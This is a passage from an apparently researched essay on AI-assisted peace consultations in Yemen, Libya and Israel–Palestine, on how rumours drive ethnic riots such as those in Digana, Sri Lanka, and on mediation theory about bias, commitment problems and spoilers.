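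Participants wrote in spoken dialects, which differ from the standard Arabic of most books and newspapers. UN staff worked with experts at Birzeit University and the American University of Beirut to build Lisan, a collection of text in Yemeni, Libyan, Iraqi and Sudanese dialects. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) suggests that newer commercial models for Arabic have reduced the need for such projects. Organisers would still have to compare error rates across dialects to find out whether the software is more accurate for some regions than for others.

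A later consultation in Yemen relied much more on language models. CMI, the Finnish mediation organisation, had helped senior party figures write a vision of Yemen in 2040 as a federal democratic republic. From January to March 2025, it asked 150 younger party members and independents what they thought of the vision. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026), written by a CMI adviser, describes the method. CMI's WhatsApp chatbot asked ten open questions, and about 60 percent of the replies were voice messages, which OpenAI's Whisper model transcribed.

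Seventy-seven percent viewed the vision favourably. Only 8.7 percent, or about 13 people, were mostly negative, mainly because of disagreement over whether Yemen should stay united or the south should become independent. Participants had read the whole vision before answering, so anyone who wanted southern independence had to begin by objecting to a plan for a single state. A majority framing can thus shape a consultation before AI is used.

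The consultation was more useful for finding disagreements. Participants split almost evenly on three questions: whether reconciliation is possible without a political settlement first, whether foreign involvement helps, and whether democracy or stability should come first. CMI reported these splits and did not ask the AI to write text that avoided them.

### Who was missing

Limited internet access and organisers' recruitment methods both kept some people out. In Yemen in 2020, the envoy's office found participants through Yemeni and international organisations. Most worked in civil society, only 57 percent lived inside Yemen, and 30 to 35 percent were women. CMI's later participants came from 17 of Yemen's 21 governorates, but parties had nominated them. Kufus acknowledges that this probably favoured well-connected young people over activists without a party, and that the need for digital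 skills excluded people in rural areas with poor internet access.

An open invitation doesn't ensure that participants are representative, as Libya's Structured Dialogue showed in 2026. About 120 Libyans met from December 2025 to June 2026 to discuss the country's government, economy, security and human rights, while UNSMIL collected opinions online. UNSMIL describes the online consultation as surveys and virtual discussions, not AI mediation, but the figures are a useful guide to who answers online. UNSMIL's *Have Your Say Public Survey Results* (2026) reports 5,964 survey participants, of whom 78 percent had university degrees and only 15 percent were women. Women made up 35 percent of the members who met in person, according to *Opening remarks by SRSG Hanna Tetteh* (Tetteh, 2026), the same share as the quota Dispatch Risk reported in *Libya* (2025).

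Recruitment methods can also change the result. A UN release reprinted by Future Media News describes an earlier Libyan online poll in which 86 percent of the self-selected respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. People in the UN's other consultations, held in person and online, were more likely than the poll's respondents to support dissolving existing institutions and convening a new political forum. A bigger online poll would probably have shown the same difference. UNSMIL sensibly added telephone surveys, of 1,400 people in the earlier exercise and 1,500 in 2026.

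Some people joined the consultations but could not participate fully. Muna Luqman, who founded a Yemeni aid organisation, liked the 2020 consultation but couldn't answer most of the open questions before the next one appeared. Luqman said in OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen* that this lost a lot of information. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to keep refreshing the page because of slow internet. In Libya, roughly half of those who signed on were still writing answers at the end, according to a 2021 Washington Post article reprinted by Chitral News. CMI's chatbot let people reply when they had a connection, and 94 percent completed all ten questions. However, their parties had endorsed them, so the chatbot may not fully explain the high completion rate.

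### Keeping participants safe

Anonymity was the main protection for participants in the UN and Israeli–Palestinian dialogues. Baider said Yemenis talked freely because nobody could see their names. But organisers still have to ask which side people belong to, and each extra detail they collect makes a person easier to identify.

CMI stored no names, but it did ask for gender, age, location and party. The 150 participants were spread across 17 governorates, an average of about nine in each. A young woman from a small party might be the only person in the data who fits her description, and the party official who nominated her could probably recognise her. CMI restricted the raw data to its own staff and kept it on servers in Europe. But a WhatsApp conversation stays on the participant's phone unless she deletes it, and someone at a checkpoint could read it. Konya and colleagues limited the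 personal details they requested, partly to prevent participants from being identified by them.

Recordings carry a different risk because a voice can identify an unnamed speaker. In Derry/Londonderry, where people had reason to fear that recordings might leak, participants signed consent forms and could pause the recording with a large button. The charity supplied the recording devices. Dembrane used its own transcription models and deleted the data after 30 days. These are sensible precautions, but readers of a summary could still recognise who told a distinctive story about a local shooting.

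People who negotiate or hold office can rarely remain anonymous. In November 2020, 17 women took part in UN-led political talks on Libya. Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya, recalled that fake Facebook pages appeared almost immediately to shame the women and intimidate their families (Costa, 2025). Facebook removed accounts within 24 hours when the UN reported them, but one woman withdrew from the talks.

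The young Libyans in Williams's online sessions were much safer, but they had no vote in the negotiations. Berman (2023) argues that digital consultation can perpetuate women's exclusion by replacing in-person participation, where they could confront opponents of gender equality directly. An anonymous session is a good way to hear from women who can't safely speak in public, but holding one doesn't justify leaving them out of the talks.

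Altiok's *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking* makes more general criticisms of the UN sessions, based on interviews with participants in Libya and Yemen. Its preliminary findings, from 2023, were that the tools worsened digital divides, created new privacy concerns and broke "do no harm" principles. These findings conflict with the praise from Luqman and Baider, whose interviews the UN published on its own website. Altiok's abstract doesn't give the number of people who raised each problem, so neither source shows how common good or bad experiences were.

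### Who could correct the AI's text

Participants had the most control in the Israeli–Palestinian process, because representatives of both peoples could send statements back and everyone could vote against them. But a final vote can't restore a demand that has been lost before it. During the live dialogue, people voted on unchecked Google machine translations of one another's answers. The organisers warned them about this and asked them to write clearly. If a bad translation made a Palestinian's answer sound hostile, Israelis might have voted it down before any reviewer saw it.

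In Derry/Londonderry, facilitators reviewed the AI's summaries and showed them to participants, who could point out errors and omissions before each day's version became final. This kind of review is easier with 30 people in one room than with 1,000 online. It also depends on someone being willing to say, in front of neighbours, that the summary left out an unpopular point.

CMI's staff made the corrections in Yemen. They checked the transcripts and translations, compared the AI's themes with the original answers, and found that the AI sometimes failed to distinguish "federalism" from "decentralisation". Those words can mean very different things to someone who wants the south to govern itself. Participants received the final report but didn't vote on it first. With 150 people giving up to ten answers each, there were at most 1,500 answers, or around 375,000 words at the average length Kufus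 gives. A small team can read that much in a few weeks, but it couldn't read the answers of 10,000 people in that time, so the AI's work is hardest to check in large consultations, where it helps most.

### Whether any decision changed

The Washington Post article credits Remesh's software with helping to negotiate peace agreements in Yemen and Libya. The timing doesn't support this for Yemen, because Griffiths had sent both parties a draft agreement in March 2020 and a revised version in April, two months before the online consultation. In OSESGY's *Concerns and hopes of Yemenis at heart of UN plans*, Griffiths said the declaration under negotiation covered a ceasefire, salaries and the reopening of Sana'a airport. The consultation showed that many Yemenis wanted measures like these, which may have helped Griffiths argue for them. But the parties were still negotiating and fighting afterwards,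 and Luqman complained that civil servants still had no salaries.

In Libya, the January 2021 session came just after a UN advisory committee had met to discuss an interim government. The 1,000 participants endorsed a plan that was already under way, and delegates interviewed candidates for a unity government in February. The elections the participants wanted in December 2021 did not take place. In June 2026, Hanna Tetteh, the current head of UNSMIL, was still talking about creating the conditions for national elections.

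Williams used answers from five sessions, held over five months and mostly with young people, to rebut the claim that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections. The rebuttal could matter in a country where armed groups and foreign governments spread propaganda, even if it didn't change the negotiators' decisions. But using the answers this way also gave the UN a reason to publicise the ones that supported its own plan.

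The 2026 consultation was more clearly connected to the discussions. UNSMIL's *Libyan people define priority issues for Libya’s Structured Dialogue* reports that an online survey of more than 1,000 people was one factor in choosing the topics, and that the dialogue's members received later results as they worked. But the members' recommendations aren't binding. UNSMIL's *Members of Structured Dialogue’s National Reconciliation and Human Rights Track highlight recommendations* reports that when some of them presented their conclusions online, members of the public asked how these would be implemented.

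The other projects' results also reached officials, but they aren't known to have changed any decisions. CMI gave its findings to the Yemeni party representatives who had worked on the vision, for use in later planning. Co-operation Ireland presented the panel's recommendations to the local council. According to People Powered, the council has come "fully on board", but the case study doesn't identify any policy the council adopted.

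ALLMEP has the strongest claim to influence, though the effect of the dialogue is hard to separate from that of its other lobbying. ALLMEP's *The People's Peace Summit* (2026) notes that the New York Declaration, which 142 countries supported, gave civil society a formal place in its plans. Many of the recommendations behind this came from a civil society gathering in Paris in June 2025. In June 2024, before the original process finished, the G7 countries had promised to coordinate support for peacebuilders. The international fund that participants endorsed that summer was already ALLMEP's main campaign. Britain agreed to host a conference in March 2026 to help set up the fund, but it went on hold after the war with Iran.

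## Rumours, riots and the timing of violence

Most of the dialogues in Yemen, Libya, and Israel and Palestine took weeks or months to organise, but an ethnic riot can start and spread within a day, often after a rumour about something the other group has done. AI-mediated deliberation might help prevent riots if they depend on what ordinary people believe about each other, but it would help much less if they depend on politicians and gangs who want them to happen. Researchers disagree about how much each matters.

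### What a rumour does for a crowd

Horowitz's *Group Loyalty and Ethnic Violence* draws on data from more than 150 deadly ethnic riots in over 50 countries. Very often, people hear powerful rumours immediately before the killing starts, for example that the other group has poisoned the water supply or that its army is on the march. These rumours are almost always false. Horowitz thinks they matter because people who believe that others are coming to kill them can attack first and regard it as self-defence.

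In *Lethal Ethnic Riots*, Horowitz and Varshney (2003) give two examples of false rumours. People in Sri Lanka heard that a Tamil army was about to invade the south, and a nearly identical story about an Ibo army circulated in northern Nigeria. A crowd can also see its violence as punishment for a crime that the government has ignored.

On Horowitz's account, rumours lead to riots only when there is also existing hostility, an event that enrages people and little risk from the police. Rioters tend to judge that risk accurately, and Horowitz knows of no case in which more attackers died than targets. A strong police presence may therefore stop a crowd even if it still believes the rumour.

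Two other political scientists, Paul Brass and Steven Wilkinson, explain Indian riots mainly through politics, and E-International Relations contrasts them with scholars who emphasise civil society. Brass describes networks of activists, politicians and criminals who maintain tension and turn an incident into a riot when it suits them. Wilkinson emphasises elections, arguing that a state government that needs minority votes will order its police to stop a riot. This resembles Horowitz's account of Malaya, where Malay politicians compromised because they needed Chinese voters.

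Horowitz accepts that some people spread rumours deliberately, but thinks it is more important to ask why others believe them. If ordinary people aren't willing to kill, a manipulator has to look for another opportunity. The two explanations are fairly easy to combine. An organiser can choose the moment and may know that the police won't interfere, but still needs a story that people are ready to accept.

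For *Rumor Has It*, Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017) surveyed people in areas affected by insurgency to find out who believes rumours. They found no evidence that education, income, age or gender makes a difference. Poynter (2017) reports that the most important factors in the two Southeast Asian conflict zones Greenhill and Oppenheim studied were how secure people felt, what they already believed and how often they had heard the rumour. If so, a course in spotting false news probably won't do much to stop people who expect to be attacked from believing rumours.

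People who were more receptive to rumours also tended to think that the conflict could never be resolved. This is a correlation, so believing rumours may make people despair of peace, or despair may make rumours seem more plausible. Leaders probably have some influence on both. Schon's *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* connects civilians' judgements of rumours in Syria to contests between elites over how to describe the conflict.

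### Why some Indian cities stayed calm

Ashutosh Varshney's research on India offers the most hopeful evidence for people who want to prevent riots by bringing groups together. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society*, Varshney (2001) examines whether ties between ethnic communities help to contain conflict. His team recorded Hindu–Muslim violence across India from 1950 to 1995 and found that eight cities with 6 percent of the population had 46 percent of the riot deaths. In December 1992, an estimated 200 to 300 million people watched on television as Hindu militants destroyed a mosque in Ayodhya. Riots broke out in some cities but not in others, although people in all of them had seen the same provocation.

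To find out why, Varshney matched three riot-prone cities with three much calmer ones with similar proportions of Hindus and Muslims. He paired Ahmedabad with Surat, Aligarh with Calicut, and Hyderabad with Lucknow. The best predictor of peace was whether a city had associations with members from both communities, such as trade unions, business groups and political parties. These associations stopped rumours, improved communication and pressured violent people, partly because they had much to lose if their members split along religious lines. Friendly contact between neighbours helped too, but politicians and gangs could destroy it more easily.

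Aligarh lacked such associations. During the Ayodhya crisis, newspapers there passed on unchecked rumours, peace committees could not form and 75 people died, according to Varshney's account, which Chapple, Malek and colleagues summarise in *World of Philosophy*.

Varshney uses the history of Ahmedabad to answer the objection that riots destroy associations, rather than associations preventing riots. The city had strong civic organisations and stayed calm during the partition of India in 1947. The organisations then declined for reasons unrelated to religious tension. In 1969, after that decline, a rumour that a Muslim had killed a cow led to five days of rioting and 633 deaths.

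Horowitz has a different objection, that Lucknow and Calicut may be peaceful because they don't split neatly into two sides. Lucknow's Muslims are divided between Sunni and Shia, and Calicut has caste divisions among Hindus as well as a large Christian community. Varshney replies with the example of Bhiwandi, a city with a serious Hindu–Muslim divide and frequent riots in the 1970s and 1980s. Residents formed mixed organisations to work on problems such as sanitation and electricity, and the city had no riots from 1985 onwards, even in the very violent years from 1990 to 1993.

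Wilkinson's theory raises a further problem because two of the three pairs compare cities in different states, whose governments may have had very different reasons to protect Muslims. Only Ahmedabad and Surat, both in Gujarat, had the same state government. Three pairs are too few to separate the effect of associations from that of politicians, although the cases of Bhiwandi and Ahmedabad make it hard to dismiss associations altogether.

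### Four days around Digana

Digana is a town in Sri Lanka's Kandy District, where Sinhalese, most of them Buddhist, greatly outnumber Muslims. The Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka (HRCSL) held hearings two months after the 2018 riots there, but took seven years to publish its *Report of the Inquiry into Violent Events in Digana and Environs* (2025).

The trouble began at about 1 am on 22 February, when a lorry hit the side mirror of a three-wheeled taxi near the town of Theldeniya. People from the taxi followed the lorry to a petrol station and beat its Sinhalese driver, H.G. Kumarasinghe. Police arrested four Muslim men. The table below shows what happened after Kumarasinghe died.

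| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 5.20 am | Kumarasinghe dies in hospital |
| 10.30 pm | About 200 people protest at the junction leading to his village, then leave peacefully |
| 4 March, 8.30 pm | Young people gather at the same junction |
| 9.30 pm | Reports come in that a shop there has burned down; police arrest 24 people |
| 5 March, 11 am | Protesters in Theldeniya demand the release of people in custody |
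| About 2 pm | Another crowd in Digana, 13 km away, begins attacking Muslim homes and shops |
| 3.30 pm | The government imposes a curfew; at about this time a mob burns a house in which a young Muslim man dies |
| 4.30 pm | The army arrives |
| 6 March | The violence falls to 42 incidents, from 270 the day before |
| 7 March, 6 am | The government lifts the curfew |
| 7 am | A crowd gathers at a Buddhist temple in Poojapitiya, where someone has broken three small windows |
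| Later that day | Attacks resume, a grenade kills a man in the crowd, and police count 254 incidents |
| 4 pm | The government reimposes the curfew |

The government also declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other platforms for about a week. HRCSL dates the emergency to 7 March, while Human Rights Watch's *State of Emergency Declared in Sri Lanka* (2018) gives 6 March. The violence had largely stopped by the morning of 8 March, but the army had also deployed in large numbers by then, so the timing is weak evidence that blocking social media worked.

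False stories circulated throughout. One was that the four suspects had been released on bail, which fits Horowitz's idea that rioters see themselves as punishing a crime the state has ignored. Someone posted a photograph on Facebook of Kumarasinghe's body during the post-mortem and blamed his attackers for the surgeon's cuts. The three broken windows led to a story that Muslims had murdered the temple's chief monk, who was alive but ill in bed. Commission staff investigated a report that four people had burned to death in a shop and found four charred mannequins.

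Even people with authority in the community had trouble stopping the crowd. On 7 March, police turned the crowd back from the road to Akurana, a town with many Muslims, and took it to the temple. A senior monk, a police commander and a major general told people to go home, but some of them left and attacked Muslim houses and shops instead. The grenade then exploded, and people heard that Muslims had killed monks.

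HRCSL concluded that the violence was premeditated, which supports Brass. White flags of mourning appeared in towns along the main road but not in the dead man's village, attackers picked out Muslim shops, and some people reportedly arrived by bus. One shopkeeper said a business rival was among the attackers. The commission found that organised groups had spread the false claims about police inaction to incite others. It also warned against exaggerating the role of social media, since mobs had attacked Sri Lankan Muslims as early as 1915.

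The police also contributed to the problem, though how much is disputed. In Digana, fewer than 50 officers faced about 2,000 people, according to the region's senior police officer. Gulf Times' *Police, politicians accused of joining Lanka ethnic riots* reports that worshippers at one mosque said police had beaten them. HRCSL accepts that a few officers may have supported the violence but found no sign that the police as a whole did. By March 2025, no court had convicted anyone of inciting the violence.

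### Eleven days, then sixteen hours

Local police, monks and Muslim representatives met several times before the riots, between 26 February and 4 March. They discussed the arrests, a peaceful funeral, a job for Kumarasinghe's wife and money for the family. The village's chief monk told the commission that he and the police had prevented any violence there.

This may be true, although officers also guarded the roads to the village. But the crowds went to Digana, where the police hadn't expected trouble. A local agreement restrains only the people who feel bound by it. Most of those arrested across the area lived within 5 to 10 km of the places attacked, which was close enough to walk there but often far enough that victims didn't recognise them.

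The attacks on Digana came eleven days after the assault but only about 16 hours after the first fire. The Israeli–Palestinian process on Remesh ran from April to July, CMI's consultation in Yemen took about three months, and the panel in Derry/Londonderry met over two weekends. Faster software wouldn't close the gap between these timescales, because the Habermas Machine already drafts a statement within seconds and most of the time goes on recruiting participants, earning their trust and checking translations.

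Once the first shop was on fire, it was probably too late to set up a useful AI dialogue. Eleven days might be enough to reconvene a group whose members already knew each other, but the projects described so far haven't tried this in a crisis. The group would also have needed people with influence in Digana as well as in the village.

### Checking rumours by text message

Some organisations try to correct the rumour itself. In 2012 and 2013, members of the Orma and Pokomo communities massacred each other in Kenya's Tana Delta, an area with little local media. The Sentinel Project (2015), a non-profit that works to prevent mass atrocities, investigated the violence and set up a rumour-checking service called Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?"

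Residents report rumours they have heard, and staff decide which are most urgent. According to The Communication Initiative, staff check each rumour with trained volunteers, religious leaders, police, aid groups and the media before sending out a reply. The Sentinel Project's *Una Hakika Phase 1 Results* (2015) reports 200 volunteers, 1,591 direct subscribers (about one in 15 adult mobile phone users in the area) and 369 rumour investigations and community interventions.

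The service clearly attracted users, but these figures don't show whether it prevented violence, which would require a comparison with similar places that had no such service. The Sentinel Project's public report discusses continued violence as well as high levels of trust. The wider field also lacks this evidence, and Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *Learnings from the Sentinel Project* calls for organisations to measure the impact of such work better.

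Horowitz would expect corrections to fail once a riot has begun. *Running Amok*, a critical Los Angeles Times review of his book on riots, quotes the view that crowds are "exceedingly unlikely" to pay attention to more reliable information. The failed appeal at the Poojapitiya temple supports this view. Una Hakika seems more likely to stop a rumour early, while people are still asking whether it is true.

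A correction has to reach the people who heard the rumour. Shortly before the Digana riots, a video spread the accusation that a Muslim restaurant in Ampara, in eastern Sri Lanka, was putting sterilisation pills in food. A government laboratory found none. HRCSL notes that this result got much less publicity than the accusation, and officials in Kandy said the story had made Sinhalese residents suspicious of Muslims there too.

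### When people leave Facebook

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) found that people in Bosnia thought worse of other ethnic groups after leaving Facebook. This is the opposite of what we might expect if social media spreads rumours. The researchers randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts or keep using them, and 353 people completed the study. They chose the week in July 2019 around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when people talk about the war more than usual.

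People who left Facebook ended the week with 0.24 standard deviations less regard for other ethnic groups. They were also less anxious and knew less about the news. Almost all of the decline in regard was among people in ethnically uniform towns. Those who left had spent more time with friends and family, so the researchers suggest that some had replaced an online network that included other groups with conversations with people like themselves. This resembles one explanation for the Congolese radio experiment, in which encouraging people to talk made them less tolerant.

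The explanation came after the result, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison between towns in advance. People told to leave Facebook were also more likely to drop out of the study: 60 percent finished, compared with about 75 percent of those told to stay. If people with many friends in other ethnic groups were the least willing to give up Facebook, the leavers who finished would have seemed less friendly to other ethnic groups from the start. However, the two study groups were similar on the characteristics the team measured.

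Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker then repeated the experiment in Cyprus (*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, 2023). They found no overall effect on attitudes, though part of the sample showed a similar difference between ethnically mixed and uniform areas. The Bosnian result therefore doesn't show that Facebook generally improves ethnic relations, but the two experiments together are evidence against assuming that less social media means less hostility.

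Research on violence is also mixed. Tähtinen (2021), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, found that access to Facebook reduced conflict on average but may have escalated it where ethnic tension was especially high. A government considering a shutdown also has to think about the people under attack. In Digana, one man learned that the family home was on fire from his brother's WhatsApp message, which the block would have stopped if it had been sent two days later.

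Showing people the other side's posts doesn't seem to help either. In *Outgroup Avoidance*, Weiss, Siegel and Scacco (2025) put Palestinian posts in Jewish Israelis' Facebook feeds for 14 days. Their attitudes didn't change, and they later looked at slightly less Palestinian content than before.

### Community Notes and AI fact-checking

Community Notes publishes a correction only when raters with opposing viewpoints find it helpful, so notes on contested subjects often remain undecided. No study appears to have examined the system during an ethnic riot, so its value there can only be inferred.

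Community Notes would probably be too slow to counter a rumour before violence began. A note denying that Muslims had murdered a monk would need favourable ratings within hours from people inclined to believe the rumour. Sinhala and Tamil may also have too few raters, as Greek did. Users could not add notes to private WhatsApp messages, because the system works only on X posts.

There is even less evidence about AI. Language models can write rumours cheaply in many languages, and other systems can fake voices and video. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much AI-generated rumours contributed to an ethnic riot, or whether an AI fact-checker helped to stop one. The closest recent example concerns ordinary fact-checking and did not involve a riot. *When Knowing What Is Real Saves Lives*, published by the UN's development agency (UNDP), describes how iVerify Pakistan,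 a platform the agency supports, checked claims about the nationality of a group of attackers after even responsible media had repeated them. The agency has an interest in presenting the platform as a success.

The violence in Digana gives some reason to doubt that convincing fakes are the main danger. The post-mortem photograph was real and only the caption was false, so software that detects AI-generated images would not have flagged it. If Horowitz is right that rumours spread because people are ready to believe them, producing more rumours may have less effect than expected. A fake recording of a monk calling for help could still be much more persuasive than a text message.

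An AI fact-checker would also lack the most important information, because someone had to contact the temple to find out whether the monk was alive, and someone had to examine the mannequins. A language model could then translate the findings and send them to thousands of people in minutes, which would be useful if they trusted the sender. But a model that presented "both sides" of the murder story, as several did with atrocities in Kryshtal's audit, would help spread it.

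### Building ties without supplying a rumour

Varshney's findings suggest that AI deliberation could be most useful long before any violence, if it helps people from different groups form lasting ties. This is an inference from his study of unions and business groups whose members dealt with each other for years. Most AI systems in this field don't offer that kind of contact. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to each other, and the UN's online dialogues kept people anonymous for their safety. If a B speaker hears that A speakers are arming themselves, they can't phone an anonymous participant to check.

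An organiser who wanted such ties could use the AI to help an existing mixed association, such as a traders' group or a parents' committee, work through a practical problem. Bhiwandi's organisations did this without AI. After the 2018 riots, residents near Kandy set up a group called the Road to Reconciliation, led by a Buddhist monk. Its secretary told HRCSL that it met every two months, alternating between a temple and a mosque.

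People with such contacts may also be willing to protect each other. Global Voices' *Sri Lanka declares a state of emergency following anti-Muslim violence* (2018) includes a journalist's report that a monk and some young Sinhalese spent a night at a mosque during the riots to keep it safe. The report doesn't indicate whether they knew the worshippers.

Something said in a deliberation can also become the basis of a rumour. In May 2019, three weeks after Islamist bombers killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka, a Muslim trader wrote on Facebook, "Don't laugh more, 1 day u will cry." Global Voices' *Anti-Muslim attacks stoke tensions and incite fear amongst mourning Sri Lankans* (2019) reports that people allegedly read this as a warning of another attack. Within hours, riots spread to other parts of the province and a neighbouring district.

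No AI-written summary is known to have started a riot, but one could plausibly be misread in the same way. Suppose a summary in the invented country includes the sentence "Some B speakers said they would defend their schools by any means." The original answer may have been about lawsuits and strikes. Someone leaks a screenshot of the sentence, and by evening A speakers are hearing that B speakers have weapons in their schools. Someone who joined the dialogue to wreck it could even word an answer so that its summary would be misread this way.

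Anonymity would make such a rumour harder to deny. Visitors to the Poojapitiya temple could confirm that the chief monk was alive, but organisers can't produce an anonymous participant to explain what she meant, and publishing her full answer might identify her. Organisers could instead let a few trusted people from each community read the original answers in advance, so that someone A speakers trust can say publicly what the B speaker wrote. They could also avoid publishing in the days around a funeral, an election or the anniversary of a massacre.

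## What peace mediators do that a consensus-writing system does not

The leaders in peace talks, unlike the monks and officials who met before the Digana riots, usually command fighters, so they can stop a war by signing an agreement and keeping it. Persuading them to do both takes more than a text that both sides like.

### Carrying messages, drafting and applying pressure

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation in international crises between 1918 and 2001. In facilitation, the mediator passes information between the parties. In formulation, the mediator also proposes terms. In manipulation, the mediator uses threats and rewards, such as sanctions or aid, to push the parties towards a deal.

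Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped calm the crisis. Facilitation did most to reduce tension in the long run. Formulation, the style that AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine mostly use, did not have the strongest effect on any of the three outcomes. These systems can't offer aid or threaten sanctions.

Other research broadly agrees that pressure helps mediators secure agreements. Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) describe experiments in *Mediating International Crises* in which a manipulative mediator got better results than one limited to facilitation. A review for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA, 2017) reports that coercive mediation produces faster agreements, though some studies find them less durable. Mediators who can threaten sanctions are usually powerful states that choose which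 crises to enter, so their success may partly reflect that choice.

### Why wars continue after the parties agree

Civil wars rarely end in a negotiated settlement, but the parties can often agree on a text. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The parties held formal talks in 17 of them, and 94 percent of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. Yet only eight of the wars ended in a successful settlement.

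Walter's explanation is that neither side can safely keep its promises. After a war between states, each army can go home and defend its own border, but after a civil war the rival forces have to disband or merge. A side that has given up its weapons can't punish the other for cheating. Both sides may therefore sincerely want peace and still prefer to go on fighting, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel forces in Rhodesia, said he would rather control the army and let his opponent Ian Smith have every seat in parliament than the reverse.

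An outside power can solve this problem by promising to protect both sides while they disarm. Settlements succeeded in all six wars where a foreign state gave such a guarantee, and in two of the 35 wars without one. Most of those 35 wars never had talks, so a fairer comparison is with the 11 that did, where the same two settlements succeeded. The two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, had no organised partisan armies to disband.

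There are only six cases, and Walter classified them in a way that favours the theory. A very large foreign force counted as a guarantee if it brought peace, which makes success part of the definition. Walter also counted Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990. The evidence that guarantees help is therefore weaker than a perfect record suggests, but the explanation of why agreed texts fail is still convincing.

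A permanent minority can face the same problem without a war. Suppose A speakers agree to fund state schools that teach in B, and B speakers agree to close the private schools they have run for decades. An AI mediator writes this up, and 80 percent of each group approves. Two years later, parliament cuts the funding by 70 votes to 30. The A speakers who approved the statement may have meant it, but they couldn't bind the next parliament, and B speakers no longer have their own schools.

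A mutual veto or an independent court might have protected them, but better wording wouldn't have. Walter found that settlements with extensive power-sharing needed less outside protection. Sudan's 1972 agreement had detailed federal provisions, and for outside protection it relied on little more than a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie. War returned in 1983, when the Sudanese government abolished the south's autonomy. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2024) also discusses power-sharing and external guarantees together as ways to make promises credible.

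### Why people may not believe a neutral mediator

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) uses game theory to argue that neutrality can make a mediator less believable. This argument bears on AI mediation because its supporters often present software as neutral.

In a simplified version of the model, a government holds 60 percent of some disputed land. It can stand firm or offer the rebels a deal that leaves it with 40 percent, which they would accept. If it stands firm, the rebels may fight, and a war would leave the government with 40 percent on average. The mediator has private information about the probability of war, $q$. The mediator values the government's share of the land at $m$ per unit and loses $c$ if war breaks out. The mediator then wants the government to stand firm only if

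$$0.2\,m\,(1-q) > q\,c$$

The left side is the extra land's value to the mediator multiplied by the chance of keeping it peacefully, and the right side is the expected loss from war.

A neutral mediator doesn't care who gets the land, so $m = 0$ and the left side is always zero. This mediator wants the government to concede however small the risk of war, so even if the rebels are bluffing, the mediator has a reason to warn that they will fight. The government knows this and ignores the warning.

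Now let $c = 0.3$. If the rebels are probably bluffing ($q = 0.1$), a mediator with bias $m$ wants the government to stand firm when $m$ is above about 0.17. If the rebels are probably serious ($q = 0.6$), the mediator wants this only when $m$ is above 2.25. A mediator whose bias is between these two values has a reason to tell the government the truth in both cases. A mediator with a stronger bias would encourage the government to stand firm even when war was likely.

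Kydd illustrates this with two attempts to persuade a government to back down. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and they didn't believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept a deal on Kosovo. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so a Russian warning about a NATO invasion was credible. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks, which may have mattered more than who delivered the message.

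*Biased Mediation* disputes this theory with a model in which a biased mediator whom both parties have accepted is as effective as a neutral one. Kydd also finds that honest mediation sometimes makes war more likely, since a credible mediator can encourage a government to stand firm.

Some statistical evidence favors biased mediators. In *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (2007), Svensson found that, in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2003, mediators on the government's side made a settlement more likely, while those on the rebels' side had no significant effect. Svensson argues that a government gives up authority when it signs, and a mediator it trusts can reassure it that the rebels won't exploit this. In *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), which covers 124 peace agreements, Svensson found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to secure power-sharing, outside guarantees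 and provisions on justice. Neutral mediators who mainly want the war to end may settle for a weaker agreement.

Bias also has drawbacks. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, notes that mediators biased toward the government tend to secure amnesties for its side, which may let people who abused a minority go free. Neutral mediators can still start talks or bring in a more influential country, as Sweden did in the late 1980s when it helped draw the United States into Israeli–Palestinian peacemaking. A team may also combine mediators sympathetic to each side, an approach that *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) finds particularly promising.

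Software has no stake in peace or land, but its designers can give it a similar problem by selecting its statements by how much approval they win. Speakers of language A may then doubt a message that B speakers will reject anything less than schools in B, because the system might produce that message simply to make agreement more likely. Organisers can reduce this doubt by publishing each group's votes, so that nobody has to trust the system's account. But B speakers would then have a reason to overstate their objections, just as Kydd expects parties to bluff when they talk to a human mediator.

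Even a strictly neutral procedure may look biased when the groups are unequal. Svensson describes how Norway, mediating in Sri Lanka, supported the Tamil Tigers' peace organisation so that the Tigers could negotiate more effectively. Many Sinhalese took this as favouritism. Designers of AI mediators face the same dilemma when deciding whether to count people or groups equally.

### Boycotts, fake participants and provocation

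*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think a peace threatens their interests and use violence to undermine it. Fear motivates only some spoilers. "Limited" spoilers want something specific, such as security or a share of power. "Total" spoilers want all the power and won't compromise. "Greedy" spoilers demand more when the risks are low and less when the risks are high.

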